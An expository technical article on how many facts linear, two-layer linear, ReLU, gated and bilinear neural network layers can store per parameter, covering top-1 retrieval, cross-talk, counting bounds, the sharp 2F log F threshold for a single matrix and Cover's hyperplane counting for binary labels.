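# How many facts linear, ReLU, gated and bilinear layers can store per parameter

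## Facts as key–value pairs, and how capacity is counted

A neural network computes with vectors, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the matrices that transform those vectors. An associative memory is a part of such a network that turns one vector, the key, into another vector that identifies a stored answer, the value. Language models answer factual questions without consulting a database, so their parameters must store the facts, and associative memories are a common simplified model of how. The capacity of a memory is the largest number of facts it can store with a given number of parameters. Theorists have worked out the capacity, at least roughly, for several kinds of layer, from a single matrix to the gated layers of current language models, but the answers depend a good deal on what one counts.

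Most of this work concerns the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) notes that MLPs hold two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and it treats an MLP's first matrix as a list of keys and its second as a list of values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this interpretation. In the capacity literature, the keys are instead the vectors that enter the layer and the values are the vectors that stand for the answers, and one fact may be spread over many hidden units.

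### Keys, values and top-1 retrieval

If the facts are the capitals of countries, each country has a key embedding and each capital has a value embedding, both vectors of d numbers. A fact set is a map that assigns one value to each of F keys, and M is the number of distinct values. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia et al., 2025) gives an example with two lists, (France, USA) and (Washington, Paris), where the fact set maps the first country to the second city and the second country to the first city. In a real model, the key would more likely represent a combination such as "France, capital", put together by earlier layers.

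The layer is a function g that takes a vector of length d and returns another. Given the key k for France, it returns g(k). Each value's score is the inner product of g(k) with that value's embedding. A fact counts as stored if the right value scores strictly higher than every other value, and a fact set counts as stored if this holds for all F keys. This rule is called top-1 retrieval. It matches how a language model outputs its most probable next word, because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, preserves their order.

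With 50,000 keys and 50,000 values, the rule requires a single set of weights to satisfy about 2.5 billion inequalities. But the output does not have to equal the value vector or even resemble it. Dugan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one value vector is exactly twice another. Outputting the shorter vector then retrieves the longer one, and the best way to retrieve the shorter one is to output a vector pointing in the opposite direction.

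Capacity depends on the retrieval rule. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, for a single matrix with random embeddings, top-1 retrieval needs d² to be at least about 2F log F (log is the natural logarithm throughout). The logarithm arises because the correct answer must outscore its strongest competitor.

### Margin and cross-talk

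A fact's margin is the score of the correct value minus the highest score among the other values. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the smallest margin over all facts, and the layer stores the fact set if and only if this smallest margin is positive. Doubling the last matrix doubles every margin, so the size of a margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights.

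A two-dimensional example shows how storing other facts reduces the margin. Suppose France has the key (1, 0) and Japan the key (0.6, 0.8), while Paris has the value (0, 1) and Tokyo the value (1, 0). The classical way to build a memory matrix is to add one outer product per fact, W = Σ v kᵀ. When k has length one, v kᵀ sends k to v and everything perpendicular to k to zero. Multiplying W by the key for France gives Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo, because the two keys have an inner product of 0.6. Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0.6, so the margin is 0.4. The 0.6 is cross-talk, the error that the other stored facts add to the output when the layer retrieves one of them.

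Storing a third fact, that Japan's largest city is Tokyo, under the key (0.8, 0.6) adds another 0.8 to Tokyo's score for the France query. That score rises to 1.4, and the layer answers that the capital of France is Tokyo. Only the recipe is at fault, because the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (0, 0) retrieves all three facts correctly. Capacity is defined by the best available weights, so a construction that fails at some number of facts doesn't show that the layer can't store that many. A proof that a layer cannot hold F facts has to rule out every choice of weights.

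In general, for a fact with key k and value v, and a competing value u, the outer-product matrix gives

⟨Wk, v − u⟩ = ⟨k, k⟩⟨v, v − u⟩ + Σ ⟨k′, k⟩⟨v′, v − u⟩,

where the sum runs over all the other facts (k′, v′). The first term is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. Garcia and colleagues use the same split for MLPs, with a more general measure of similarity between keys in place of ⟨k′, k⟩.

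The amount of cross-talk depends on how the embeddings are arranged. Many of the theorems assume isotropic embeddings, which are random vectors equally likely to point in any direction. Barnfield and colleagues draw them from a Gaussian distribution, while Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, draw them uniformly from the unit sphere. In d dimensions, two independent embeddings have an inner product of typical size 1/√d, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each other fact therefore adds a term of size about 1/d to the score of a wrong value, and F such terms, with random signs, add up to about √F/d. For 50,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, this total is about 0.22, while the correct value scores near 1.

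Embeddings in real language models are anisotropic. They crowd into some directions, which increases cross-talk. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a plain-language account of their work, that earlier constructions, designed for isotropic vectors, fail to store facts correctly on such embeddings. So a capacity theorem for isotropic embeddings describes a favourable case, and a layer's capacity depends on the embeddings it works with.

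### Four layers at equal size

The layers to compare are these, with bias terms left out:

| Layer | Output for input x | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | Wx | d² |
| ReLU MLP | B ReLU(Ax) | 2md |
| Gated MLP | B(Ax ⊙ σ(Gx)) | 3md |
| Bilinear MLP | B(Ax ⊙ Gx) | 3md |

W is a d × d matrix. A and G each turn the input into m numbers, one for each hidden unit, where m is the hidden width. B turns the m hidden values back into a vector of length d. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the sigmoid. Removing σ from the gated MLP gives the bilinear MLP, in which each hidden unit is the product of two linear maps of the input.

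At the same hidden width, a gated MLP has 50% more parameters than a ReLU MLP because it has a third weight matrix. If it stores more facts, the extra parameters alone might explain the result. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, kept the parameter count and amount of computation equal by cutting the width of the gated layers to two-thirds. With d = 768, the ReLU layer had 3,072 hidden units and the gated and bilinear layers had 2,048, so each layer had 4,718,592 parameters.

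A comparison can also easily give the gated layer too few parameters. In one experiment on small transformers in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), the gated layer is half as wide as the ungated one, so it has only 0.74 times as many parameters. A control for another task widens the gated layer to 340 units, or 130,560 parameters, to match the totals.

A linear memory has no hidden width, so enlarging it requires longer embeddings, which changes the problem. An MLP can grow while the embeddings stay the same. At d = 768, a linear memory has 589,824 parameters, an eighth as many as each of Shazeer's layers. Anyone comparing a matrix with an MLP therefore has to state whether d or the number of parameters is held equal. Both can match only if the MLP is quite narrow (m = d/2 for ReLU, m = d/3 for the gated kinds).

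### The counting bound

One limit applies to every layer in the table, and to any other layer one might invent. Suppose a layer has P parameters and each takes up b bits. It then has at most 2^(bP) different settings. Each setting produces one answer for each key, so the layer can realise at most 2^(bP) different fact sets on a given list of keys. The number of possible fact sets is M^F, since each of the F keys can take any of M values independently. A layer able to store every one of them needs

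2^(bP) ≥ M^F, or bP ≥ F log₂ M.

If b is constant, P must be at least of order F log M. Dugan and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues both prove this bound by about the same standard argument, which does not involve matrices, gates or embeddings.

For 200 countries with 200 capitals, the bound is about 1,530 bits. For 50,000 facts over 50,000 values, log₂ M is 15.6 and the total is about 780,000 bits, which requires at least 49,000 parameters at 16 bits each. Trained networks seem to store far fewer bits per parameter. In *Memory 2*, Liu (2026) found about 2.4 bits per parameter in a toy two-layer MLP. At that rate, the same 50,000 facts would need about 325,000 parameters.

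If fact sets must be one-to-one, as with real capitals, there are F! of them instead of F^F, and the requirement falls only from 780,000 bits to about 708,000. Reducing the number of distinct values lowers it much more. If every fact is a yes or a no, M is 2, so each fact needs one bit and 50,000 facts need 50,000 bits.

A parameter count limits how much a network can store only if the number of bits per parameter is fixed. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network can memorise N labelled points with only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, provided the points are not too close together. For 50,000 points, √N is about 224. To hold the 780,000 bits above, each of 224 parameters would need about 3,500 bits. They also proved that weights with very many bits are unavoidable when a network memorises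 this many points with so few parameters.

Nichani and colleagues give an average-case version of the bound, which does not require a model to store every possible fact set perfectly. They draw each value at random from the M options, let a learner see all the facts and write down a model of B bits, and then measure the model's cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the right answer a low probability. If all facts come up equally often, a learner with half the necessary bits has at least about half the loss of pure guessing.

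Their count, like the others, excludes the embeddings. Key vectors for 50,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions contain 50 million numbers, far more than the layer needs, and if those numbers could depend on the facts, they could encode the answers themselves. The theorems treat the embeddings as given in advance because the rest of the network also uses them, so they can't be rearranged to suit one layer.

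### What "stores more" can mean

The claim that one layer stores more than another has at least three readings, and papers do not always make clear which they intend.

One question is how F grows with the number of parameters. The counting bound limits any layer with a constant number of bits per parameter to F of order P/log M. Nichani and colleagues prove that a linear memory and an MLP both come within logarithmic factors of that rate, for isotropic embeddings and (in the linear case) one-to-one fact sets. A nonlinearity therefore cannot turn linear growth into quadratic growth. But the logarithmic factors can be large. At F = 50,000, log F is about 11 and its square is about 117, so two layers with the same growth up to logarithms may have very different capacities in practice.

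The growth rate doesn't determine the constant factor. A layer that needs 2F log F parameters to store F facts and one that needs 20F log F grow at the same rate, but for 50,000 facts the first needs 1.1 million parameters and the second 10.8 million. Asymptotic theorems usually leave these constants unspecified, so for most layers they have to be measured.

A linear layer cannot store some fact sets, even small ones. Suppose two keys both map to Tokyo and a third key, exactly halfway between them, maps to Paris. For any matrix W, Tokyo's score minus Paris's score is a linear function of the key, so if it is positive for the first two keys, it is also positive for the third. No choice of W can store all three facts, but a hidden layer with a suitable nonlinearity can. Nichani and colleagues therefore restrict their linear theorem to fact sets in which no two keys share a value, and warn that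 without this restriction the capacity may drop from about d² to as little as d.

The definition of capacity depends on which fact sets a layer must be able to store. Garcia and colleagues count the parameters a layer needs to be able to store any fact set on the given embeddings, including those in which thousands of keys share one value. Barnfield and colleagues ask whether a matrix can store a one-to-one fact set on random embeddings with high probability. A linear memory with d² parameters does well by the second standard but badly by the first.

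## What a single matrix can store

When the keys are orthogonal, the outer-product rule stores facts without cross-talk. But a d-dimensional space has only d mutually orthogonal directions, so this scheme can store at most d facts. At d = 1,024, the matrix has 1,048,576 parameters and stores at most 1,024 facts, about one per thousand parameters.

Storing more than d facts requires overlapping keys, which researchers call superposition. Nichani and colleagues showed that with random embeddings the capacity rises from d to nearly d², because the overlaps are small and mostly cancel. Their result and the sharper ones that followed cover only one-to-one fact sets (so M = F).

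### Why the strongest competitor costs a logarithm

Draw all keys and values independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d per coordinate, so that every vector has length close to 1. Under the outer-product rule, the right value then has a signal of about 1, and every score contains cross-talk of typical size √F/d. The cross-talk is a sum of many small terms with random signs, so it is approximately Gaussian, and the scores for one key look roughly like this:

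right value: 1 + (√F/d) Z
wrong values: (√F/d) Zⱼ

where Z and the Zⱼ behave like independent standard Gaussian variables.

Any particular wrong value is unlikely to outscore the right one. But there are F − 1 wrong values, and top-1 retrieval fails if a single one of them does. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds t with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2), so among F of them the expected number above t is about F exp(−t²/2). This number falls to one at t = √(2 log F). The strongest competitor thus scores about √(2F log F)/d, and it draws level with the signal when

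d² = 2F log F.

In the earlier example of 50,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the typical cross-talk of 0.22 is too small to cause an error. But the strongest wrong value scores about √(2 log 50,000) ≈ 4.65 times that, or 1.04, which is higher than the right value's score.

### Guarantees for the outer-product rule

The calculation above describes a typical key, but storing a fact set requires every key to succeed. Nichani and colleagues proved that the outer-product rule stores all F facts, with high probability, when d² is at least C F(log F)⁴ for some unspecified constant C. They computed the mean and variance of each margin, then applied a general bound on how far a polynomial of random vectors can deviate from its mean. The logarithm is raised to the fourth power because the margin is a polynomial of degree four. The theorem shows that capacity grows nearly linearly with the number of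 parameters, but its bound is very loose. Even with C = 1, it would guarantee only about 600 facts at d = 1,024, fewer than orthogonal keys allow.

Barnfield and colleagues reduced the fourth power of the logarithm to the first power and found the constant. They proved that the rule works when d²/(F log F) stays above 8. The right value's score exceeds a given wrong value's score by about 1 + (√(2F)/d)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. This difference is negative with probability of about exp(−d²/4F). There are about F² pairs of a key and a wrong value, so the expected number of failures is about F² exp(−d²/4F), which tends to zero once d² exceeds 8F log F. At d = 1,024, that allows about 13,750 facts.

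A better analysis cannot lower the 8 for this rule, because the right scores fluctuate too. Among F keys, the lowest right score is about 1 − √(2F log F)/d, and that key's strongest competitor still scores about √(2F log F)/d. The right value therefore wins only if 1 exceeds about 2√(2F log F)/d, which requires d² to exceed about 8F log F. If the right scores did not fluctuate, d² would only have to exceed about 2F log F.

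### The sharp threshold

When d²/(F log F) lies between 2 and 8, the outer-product rule retrieves most facts and misses some. Barnfield and colleagues proved that a different matrix retrieves all of them. For any fixed ε > 0, as F and d grow, the following holds with probability approaching 1:

- if d² ≥ (2 + ε)F log F, some matrix stores all F facts;
- if d² ≤ (2 − ε)F log F, no matrix does.

The matrix may depend on the embeddings in any way whatever, so the impossibility half covers every formula and every training method.

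The construction for the possibility half keeps the outer-product rule and repairs its failures. It splits the coordinates of every vector into a large block and a reserve. The large block stores all F facts with the outer-product rule, which leaves at most a fraction of order 1/log F of them with a margin below a small tolerance γ. The reserve stores only these deficient facts, also with outer products, and weights each one by 2γ minus its current margin. Scores from the two blocks add, so every deficient fact ends up with a margin near 2γ. The repair hardly changes the other facts' margins, because the reserve holds few facts and its coordinates are independent of those that determined which facts needed repair.

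This proves that a suitable matrix exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to construct one. The reserve takes up a fraction 1/(log F)^(1/8) of the coordinates, which approaches zero so slowly as F grows that it is still 74% at 48,600 facts.

To prove impossibility, we must rule out every matrix W. For fact i, with key kᵢ and value vᵢ, and a wrong value vⱼ, define the comparison matrix Aᵢⱼ = (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ. W ranks vᵢ above vⱼ exactly when its inner product with Aᵢⱼ (multiply matching entries and add them up) is positive. Suppose the comparison matrices, multiplied by some set of positive weights, add up to zero. A W that got every comparison right would have a positive inner product with this weighted sum, but any matrix's inner product with zero is zero, so no such W exists.

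The Tokyo and Paris example from the previous section is a small case of this. Keys a and b both map to Tokyo (T), and the key halfway between them, (a + b)/2, maps to Paris (P). The three comparison matrices are (T − P)aᵀ, (T − P)bᵀ and (P − T)(a + b)ᵀ/2. With weights 1, 1 and 2, they sum to zero.

For random embeddings, Barnfield and colleagues looked for weights under which the wrong values cancel the right ones. For each key, they put most of the weight on competitors about d/√F standard deviations from the centre in one chosen direction. The share of competitors that far out is roughly exp(−d²/2F). If d² is below 2F log F, this share is larger than 1/F, and averaging over the many such competitors brings the sum close to zero. Above this threshold, there would typically be no competitors that far out. A small final adjustment to the weights makes the cancellation exact.

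### How the best matrix beats the outer-product rule

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently arrived at the same constant in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, before there was a proof. They also examined what the best matrix does differently, since a matrix could store facts by raising the right scores, lowering the wrong ones, or both. They trained matrices at d = 150 with numbers of facts below, near and above the threshold, and rescaled each matrix so that the wrong scores had a standard deviation of 1. The wrong scores always followed a standard Gaussian distribution, and training had moved only the right scores, into the upper tail of that distribution.

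In these units, a right score has to exceed a threshold of about √(2 log F). Under the outer-product rule, the right scores average d/√F, with a standard deviation of 1. With 48,600 facts at d = 1,024, the threshold and the average right score are both about 4.65, so roughly half of the facts fall short, while others exceed the threshold by an unnecessary one or two units. The best matrix has about the same average but far less spread. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that its right scores concentrate, to leading order, on a single value just high enough to exceed the wrong scores.

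This also explains intuitively why no matrix can beat the constant 2. Among all matrices with the same sum of squared entries, the outer-product matrix has the highest average right score, so redistribution can even out the scores but can't raise their average. If the threshold is above that average, some facts must score below the threshold.

Giorlandino and colleagues made this argument rigorous for a simplified problem, which they call decoupled. In the real problem, all keys share one set of values, so the F² comparisons depend on one another. In the decoupled problem, every key has its own independent set of wrong values. Simulating the decoupled problem takes a lot of compute because it needs F² value vectors instead of F, and they computed accuracy curves only up to d = 150. Up to that size, accuracy fell at indistinguishable numbers of facts in the two problems, and the trained matrices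 had similar singular values. For a single matrix, the equivalence no longer depends on simulations, because both problems have proved thresholds with matching constants.

A matrix near capacity has little margin for error. The matrices that store a given set of facts form a cone, because multiplying a working matrix by a positive number gives another working matrix. This cone narrows as the number of facts increases, and it closes at capacity. The largest possible margin, relative to the size of the matrix, also shrinks. The limit of 2F log F therefore applies to exact arithmetic and noiseless keys, and a matrix that must tolerate rounding errors or noisy keys has to store fewer facts.

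Finding a good matrix is comparatively easy. Nichani and colleagues observe that a single step of gradient descent produces the outer-product matrix when the loss only rewards high scores for the right answers. More steps and a better loss can produce a matrix that stores more facts. Cross-entropy loss is a convex function of a single matrix, so it has no bad local minima. Barnfield and colleagues show that minimising it with a vanishing penalty on large weights yields a matrix that stores every fact, whenever such a matrix exists. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) derives scaling laws for stochastic gradient descent and the matrix-based optimiser Muon, and finds that over many steps both approach the optimal capacity of order d², up to logarithmic factors.

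Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the best matrix has the same capacity threshold when Gaussian embeddings are not isotropic, as long as they vary at least a little in every direction. The score is vᵀWk, so W can include factors that undo the stretching of the keys and values. The plain outer-product rule doesn't make this correction, which may partly explain why formulas designed for isotropic vectors do badly on the embeddings of real language models, although those embeddings may not be Gaussian either.

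### The capacity in facts and in bits

At d = 1,024, the equation 2F log F = d² gives F ≈ 48,600, or about one fact for every 22 parameters. That is about 47 times as many facts as orthogonal keys allow and 3.5 times the limit for the outer-product rule.

A one-to-one fact set on F keys contains about F log₂ F bits of information. At the threshold, F log F = d²/2, so the matrix stores d²/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.72 bits per parameter for any d. The exact count for one-to-one fact sets is log₂ F!, which gives 0.65 bits per parameter at 48,600 facts, and the two figures converge as F grows. Both figures measure information about the facts, and storing the weights themselves takes more bits. Nichani and colleagues proved that an outer-product memory still works after rounding each entry to a number of bits proportional to log d.

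Real matrices of moderate size do better than the leading-order formula. The theorem concerns the limit of large F and d, and √(2 log F) overstates the largest of a finite number of Gaussian variables. For 50,000 of them, the formula gives 4.65 standard deviations, while the median of the actual maximum is about 4.2. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise law. If d is the smallest dimension at which a random fact set has at least an even chance of being storable, then

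d² = F(2 log F − 3 log log F + o(log log F)),

where the last term stands for anything that grows more slowly than log log F. They obtained it from a surrogate problem, in which F² independent random directions in d² dimensions replace the correlated products of keys and values, and they have not proved it for the actual memory.

Their simulations agree well with the conjecture. For each of seven dimensions, they trained matrices on increasing numbers of facts, with a very weak penalty on large weights. The trained weights peak in size near the transition, because tiny margins require large weights to reach a low loss. The fitted slope of the peak positions against log log F was −2.97, and the conjecture predicts −3.

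Without its unspecified last term, the corrected formula gives about 69,600 facts at d = 1,024, which is 43% more than the leading-order number and amounts to 1.07 bits per parameter. The omitted term could matter at this size because log log F is only 2.4. For example, lowering the expression in brackets by 1 would add about 6% to the number of facts. The result is therefore best treated as an estimate of roughly 70,000.

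The correction also fades so slowly that, by the same formula, the gain over the leading-order value F log F = d²/2 would fall to 10% only at around 10³⁰ facts. Giorlandino and colleagues saw the same slow drift in experiments up to d = 512, where they measured the largest number of facts that training could store without an error. They recovered the predicted constant only by extrapolating to infinite dimension, which gave F log F/d² = 0.50 ± 0.01. For any matrix in practical use, 0.72 bits per parameter therefore underestimates what the best weights can store on random embeddings.

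Some uses don't require the right value to come first. If F grows in proportion to d², without the logarithm, a matrix cannot retrieve every fact exactly, but it can still rank the right values near the top. Barnfield and colleagues study a rule under which the right value must outscore the average of its k strongest competitors, which guarantees it a place among the top k. When k is 1% of all values, their formula gives a limit of F ≈ 0.123d², or about 129,000 facts at d = 1,024, though a vanishing fraction of them may break the rule. The top 1% would still contain nearly 1,300 values, so the rule suits a layer whose output later layers refine.

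### Two linear layers

Removing the nonlinearity from an MLP shows how much the second matrix contributes by itself. The layer becomes QRᵀx, where Q and R are d × m matrices with 2md parameters in total. Since QRᵀ is a d × d matrix, the two linear layers cannot store any fact set that a single d × d matrix cannot. When m is smaller than d, QRᵀ is restricted further because its rank is at most m.

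Nichani and colleagues had shown that such a layer can store a number of facts proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors, by passing the outer-product matrix through m random directions. Giorlandino and colleagues found the constant, and their construction chooses the directions more carefully. Any matrix is a sum of d separate channels, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, with a strength called the singular value. They keep the m strongest channels of the outer-product matrix and discard the rest. Let κ = m/d, and let E be the share of the total squared strength that the kept channels account for. The right scores then fall from about 1 to about E, and the variance of the wrong scores falls from F/d² to E·F/d². For the right value to win, E has to exceed √(2 log F · E·F/d²), which simplifies to

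F log F/d² < E/2.

The strengths are unequal (they follow a known curve, the quarter-circle law), so a few channels do much of the work. The strongest quarter accounts for 62% of the squared strength and the strongest half for 89%. The resulting thresholds for F log F/d² are 0.31 at κ = 0.25, 0.45 at κ = 0.5 and 0.50 at κ = 1. (Giorlandino and colleagues print 0.46 for the middle case, but their formula evaluates to 0.447.) Dividing by the number of parameters changes the order:

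| Layer | Parameters | F log F / d² | F log F per parameter | Facts at d = 1,024, leading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | d² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 48,600 |
| Two linear layers, m = d/4 | d²/2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 31,500 |
| Two linear layers, m = d/2 | d² | 0.45 | 0.45 | 43,800 |
| Two linear layers, m = d | 2d² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 48,600 |

The fairest comparison between the two linear layers and the single matrix is at m = d/2, where both have d² parameters and the same embeddings. The two layers then store about 10% fewer facts. At m = d they have twice as many parameters as the single matrix but store no more facts. This is partly because some of their parameters are redundant. Multiplying Q by any invertible m × m matrix and R by its inverse leaves their product unchanged, so m² of the 2md parameters don't affect what the layers compute.

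A narrow pair of layers, however, stores more per parameter than a full matrix. At m = d/4, it stores 65% as many facts with half the parameters. By the formula, the two break even at κ ≈ 0.41, and as κ approaches zero, the figure in the fourth column approaches 1, twice that of a single matrix. This advantage depends on the embeddings, because with equal parameters the pair at m = d/4 has embeddings with 41% more dimensions, and random vectors overlap less in higher dimensions. Some of the per-parameter difference between a narrow MLP and a square matrix is therefore likely to come from the larger embeddings rather than the nonlinearity.

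For κ below 1, the proof is incomplete. Giorlandino and colleagues first derived the thresholds with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They then proved them for the decoupled problem, with substantial help from the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, which generated a first version of the proof. For the real problem, with shared values, they used a version of the same sparse repair to prove that two linear layers can store fact sets of any size up to the threshold. They conjecture that the layers can store no more than that, and their experiments at κ = 0.25 and κ = 0.5 fit the conjecture.

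Neither of the two available impossibility arguments settles what a low-rank matrix can store. The cancelling weights of Barnfield and colleagues rule out either all matrices or none, so they cannot show that a low-rank matrix is unable to store a fact set that a full-rank one can. The averaging argument of Giorlandino and colleagues takes rank into account, but it relies on the independent competitors of the decoupled problem. At d = 1,024 and m = 512, this leaves a gap between the roughly 43,800 facts that two linear layers can store and the 48,600 that no matrix of any rank can exceed (both at leading order).

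## What a nonlinear hidden layer adds

Two linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, so anything an MLP can do that a d × d matrix can't must come from the nonlinearity between its layers. A matrix has three limitations that a nonlinearity might overcome. Increasing the width m beyond d doesn't help, most of the parameters go unused when there are few distinct values, and certain patterns can't be stored when the keys are sums of other vectors. Bilinear and ReLU layers differ in how well they overcome these limitations.

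### Where extra width stops helping

Two linear layers of any width can store no more facts than a single matrix. At d = 1,000, that matrix has 1,000,000 coefficients and can store at most about 46,500 one-to-one facts on isotropic embeddings, to leading order.

A bilinear layer also has a ceiling, which follows from elementary algebra. Each hidden unit computes a product (a·x)(g·x), which expands to a weighted sum of terms xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only d(d+1)/2 of these terms are distinct. Each of the d outputs is therefore a quadratic form with d(d+1)/2 coefficients, so the layer has at most d²(d+1)/2 free coefficients, which is 500.5 million at d = 1,000.

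With d(d+1)/2 hidden units, or about d²/2, each term can have its own unit and B can combine the terms in any way, so more units add nothing. The gains may end somewhat earlier, but not before about d²/6 units, because the layer needs at least as many free weights as there are coefficients. Each unit has 3d weights, two of which are redundant because rescaling its three weight vectors by factors that multiply to one changes nothing. At d = 1,000, matching the number of coefficients therefore takes at least about 167,000 units.

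A ReLU layer has no such ceiling. F hidden units are always enough to store F facts, provided no two keys lie on the same line through the origin. A hidden unit with weight vector w responds to a key k with ReLU(w·k). As w varies, this response has a kink where w is perpendicular to k. Different keys have kinks in different places, so no weighted sum of the F responses, with weights that aren't all zero, is zero for every w. By linear algebra, some choice of F weight vectors then makes the F × F table of responses invertible, so B can turn those responses into any outputs. This construction uses 2d parameters per fact (2,000 at d = 1,000), which is too many for a practical memory, but it shows that a wider ReLU layer can always store more.

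| Layer at d = 1,000 | Width at which gains stop | Free coefficients at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Bilinear | between 167,000 and 500,500 | 500.5 million |
| ReLU | never | no limit |

The kink argument works only for activations that aren't polynomials. Nichani and colleagues proved their capacity theorem for MLPs with polynomial activations, but the required degree rises as the number of facts grows relative to d. A fixed degree would limit capacity again, because a polynomial of fixed degree in d variables has a fixed number of coefficients.

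The linear ceiling matters in practice because the MLPs in transformers are usually wider than d, but the bilinear ceiling hardly matters. Shazeer's bilinear layers had 2,048 hidden units at d = 768, and at that d, extra width keeps helping up to at least 98,000 units. If quadratic forms needed 2 log F coefficients per fact, as matrices do, a bilinear layer at d = 1,000 could hold about 15 million one-to-one facts before extra width stopped helping. This figure is an unproven extrapolation.

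### When many keys share a value

Suppose a linear memory with d = 1,000 has to store which of two sports, basketball or baseball, each athlete plays. For an athlete with key k, retrieval depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is

(v₁ − v₂)ᵀWk = q·k, where q = Wᵀ(v₁ − v₂).

The matrix has a million parameters, but its answers depend only on the vector q, which has a thousand. The memory is therefore a single linear classifier that separates the basketball players from the baseball players with a hyperplane through the origin.

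Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed that such a classifier can separate about 2d random keys. The argument, which also appears in Cover's report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), counts the ways of dividing F keys into two groups that some hyperplane through the origin separates. Call this number C(F, d), and add one more key. Every division that worked before still works with the new key on at least one side. The new key can go on either side exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through it, and forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension from the problem. Hence

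C(F+1, d) = C(F, d) + C(F, d−1).

Solving this and dividing by the 2^F possible divisions gives the probability that a random assignment of sports is separable. It equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in F − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is exactly one half when F = 2d, and for large d it changes quickly on either side of that point. At d = 1,000, the probability that a matrix can store every athlete's sport is about 99% for 1,900 athletes, 50% for 2,000, and 1.5% for 2,100.

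These probabilities don't depend on how the sports are assigned, as long as the keys are isotropic. An isotropic key is as likely to be k as −k, and reversing a key has the same effect as changing the athlete's sport. So with 2,100 athletes, the matrix usually fails even if all of them play basketball. (A bias term would repair that particular case, but in general it raises the limit only from 2,000 to 2,002.)

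Each of these facts carries one bit, so the matrix stores about 0.002 bits per parameter at its limit, compared with 0.72 for one-to-one facts. The matrix can hold 46,500 one-to-one facts but only about 2,000 choices between two sports, even though facts with fewer possible answers usually take up less room.

If the matrix must be able to store every possible assignment, not just a typical one, the limit falls to exactly d. Any d + 1 keys are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with positive and negative coefficients, adds up to zero. Suppose the keys with positive coefficients are assigned basketball and those with negative coefficients are assigned baseball. If q·k had the right sign for every key, the same combination of the numbers q·k would be positive, but it has to be zero. A matrix can store any assignment for d linearly independent keys, because it can send them to any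 outputs.

Retrieval depends only on the differences between value vectors, and the differences among M distinct vectors span at most M − 1 dimensions. The number of matrix coefficients that affect the answers is therefore d(M − 1), which grows with M until it reaches d² at M = d + 1.

| Distinct values, at d = 1,000 | Coefficients that affect the answers | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
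| 32 | 31,000 | 3.1% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 49.9% |
| 1,001 or more | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of keys that can each be assigned two candidate values so that, for every way of choosing one candidate per key, some classifier produces those choices. *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) proves that it is d(M − 1) − 1 for linear classifiers with at least three values and at least three dimensions, which is nearly the same expression as above. The definition allows the keys and candidates to be picked for convenience, so the theorem doesn't give the capacity for random facts.

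Applying Cover's count to pairs of values gives an upper bound for random facts. A single hyperplane must separate the keys of any two values, so the two values can have at most about 2d keys between them. If F facts are spread evenly over M values, each pair has 2F/M keys, so F can be at most about Md. With 32 values and d = 1,000, the bound is about 32,000 facts. The true limit is probably a good deal lower, because the correct value for each key must score higher than all 31 others at once.

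The outer-product rule shows the same transition around M = d. In the variance calculation of Nichani and colleagues, an unrelated fact adds about 2/d² to the variance of a margin. A fact that shares either the correct value or the competing value adds about 1/d, which is 500 times as much at d = 1,000, because a value vector overlaps completely with itself but barely overlaps with a different one. With F/M keys per value, the facts that share one of these two values contribute about 2F/(Md) in total, and the unrelated facts contribute about 2F/d². The first term is larger as long as M is below d.

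With two sports, a bilinear layer can store far more athletes than a matrix, but it still has a limit. The difference between the two scores is now a single quadratic form with d(d+1)/2 coefficients. Cover showed that the rule of two random keys per coefficient holds for any family of surfaces that is linear in its coefficients, including quadratic surfaces. The limit is therefore d(d+1) athletes, or 1,001,000 at d = 1,000, about 500 times the limit for a matrix. The layer needs at most d hidden units to reach it, because any quadratic form in d variables is a weighted sum of d squares. With 1,000 hidden units, the layer has 3 million parameters and can store about one athlete for every three parameters. With only two values, adding hidden units beyond m = d doesn't raise the limit, so the layer reaches its ceiling long before m = d²/2.

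A bilinear layer loses its advantage on opposite keys. It gives k and −k the same output, so it can't assign them different sports, whereas a matrix can. Adding a constant coordinate to every key removes the problem.

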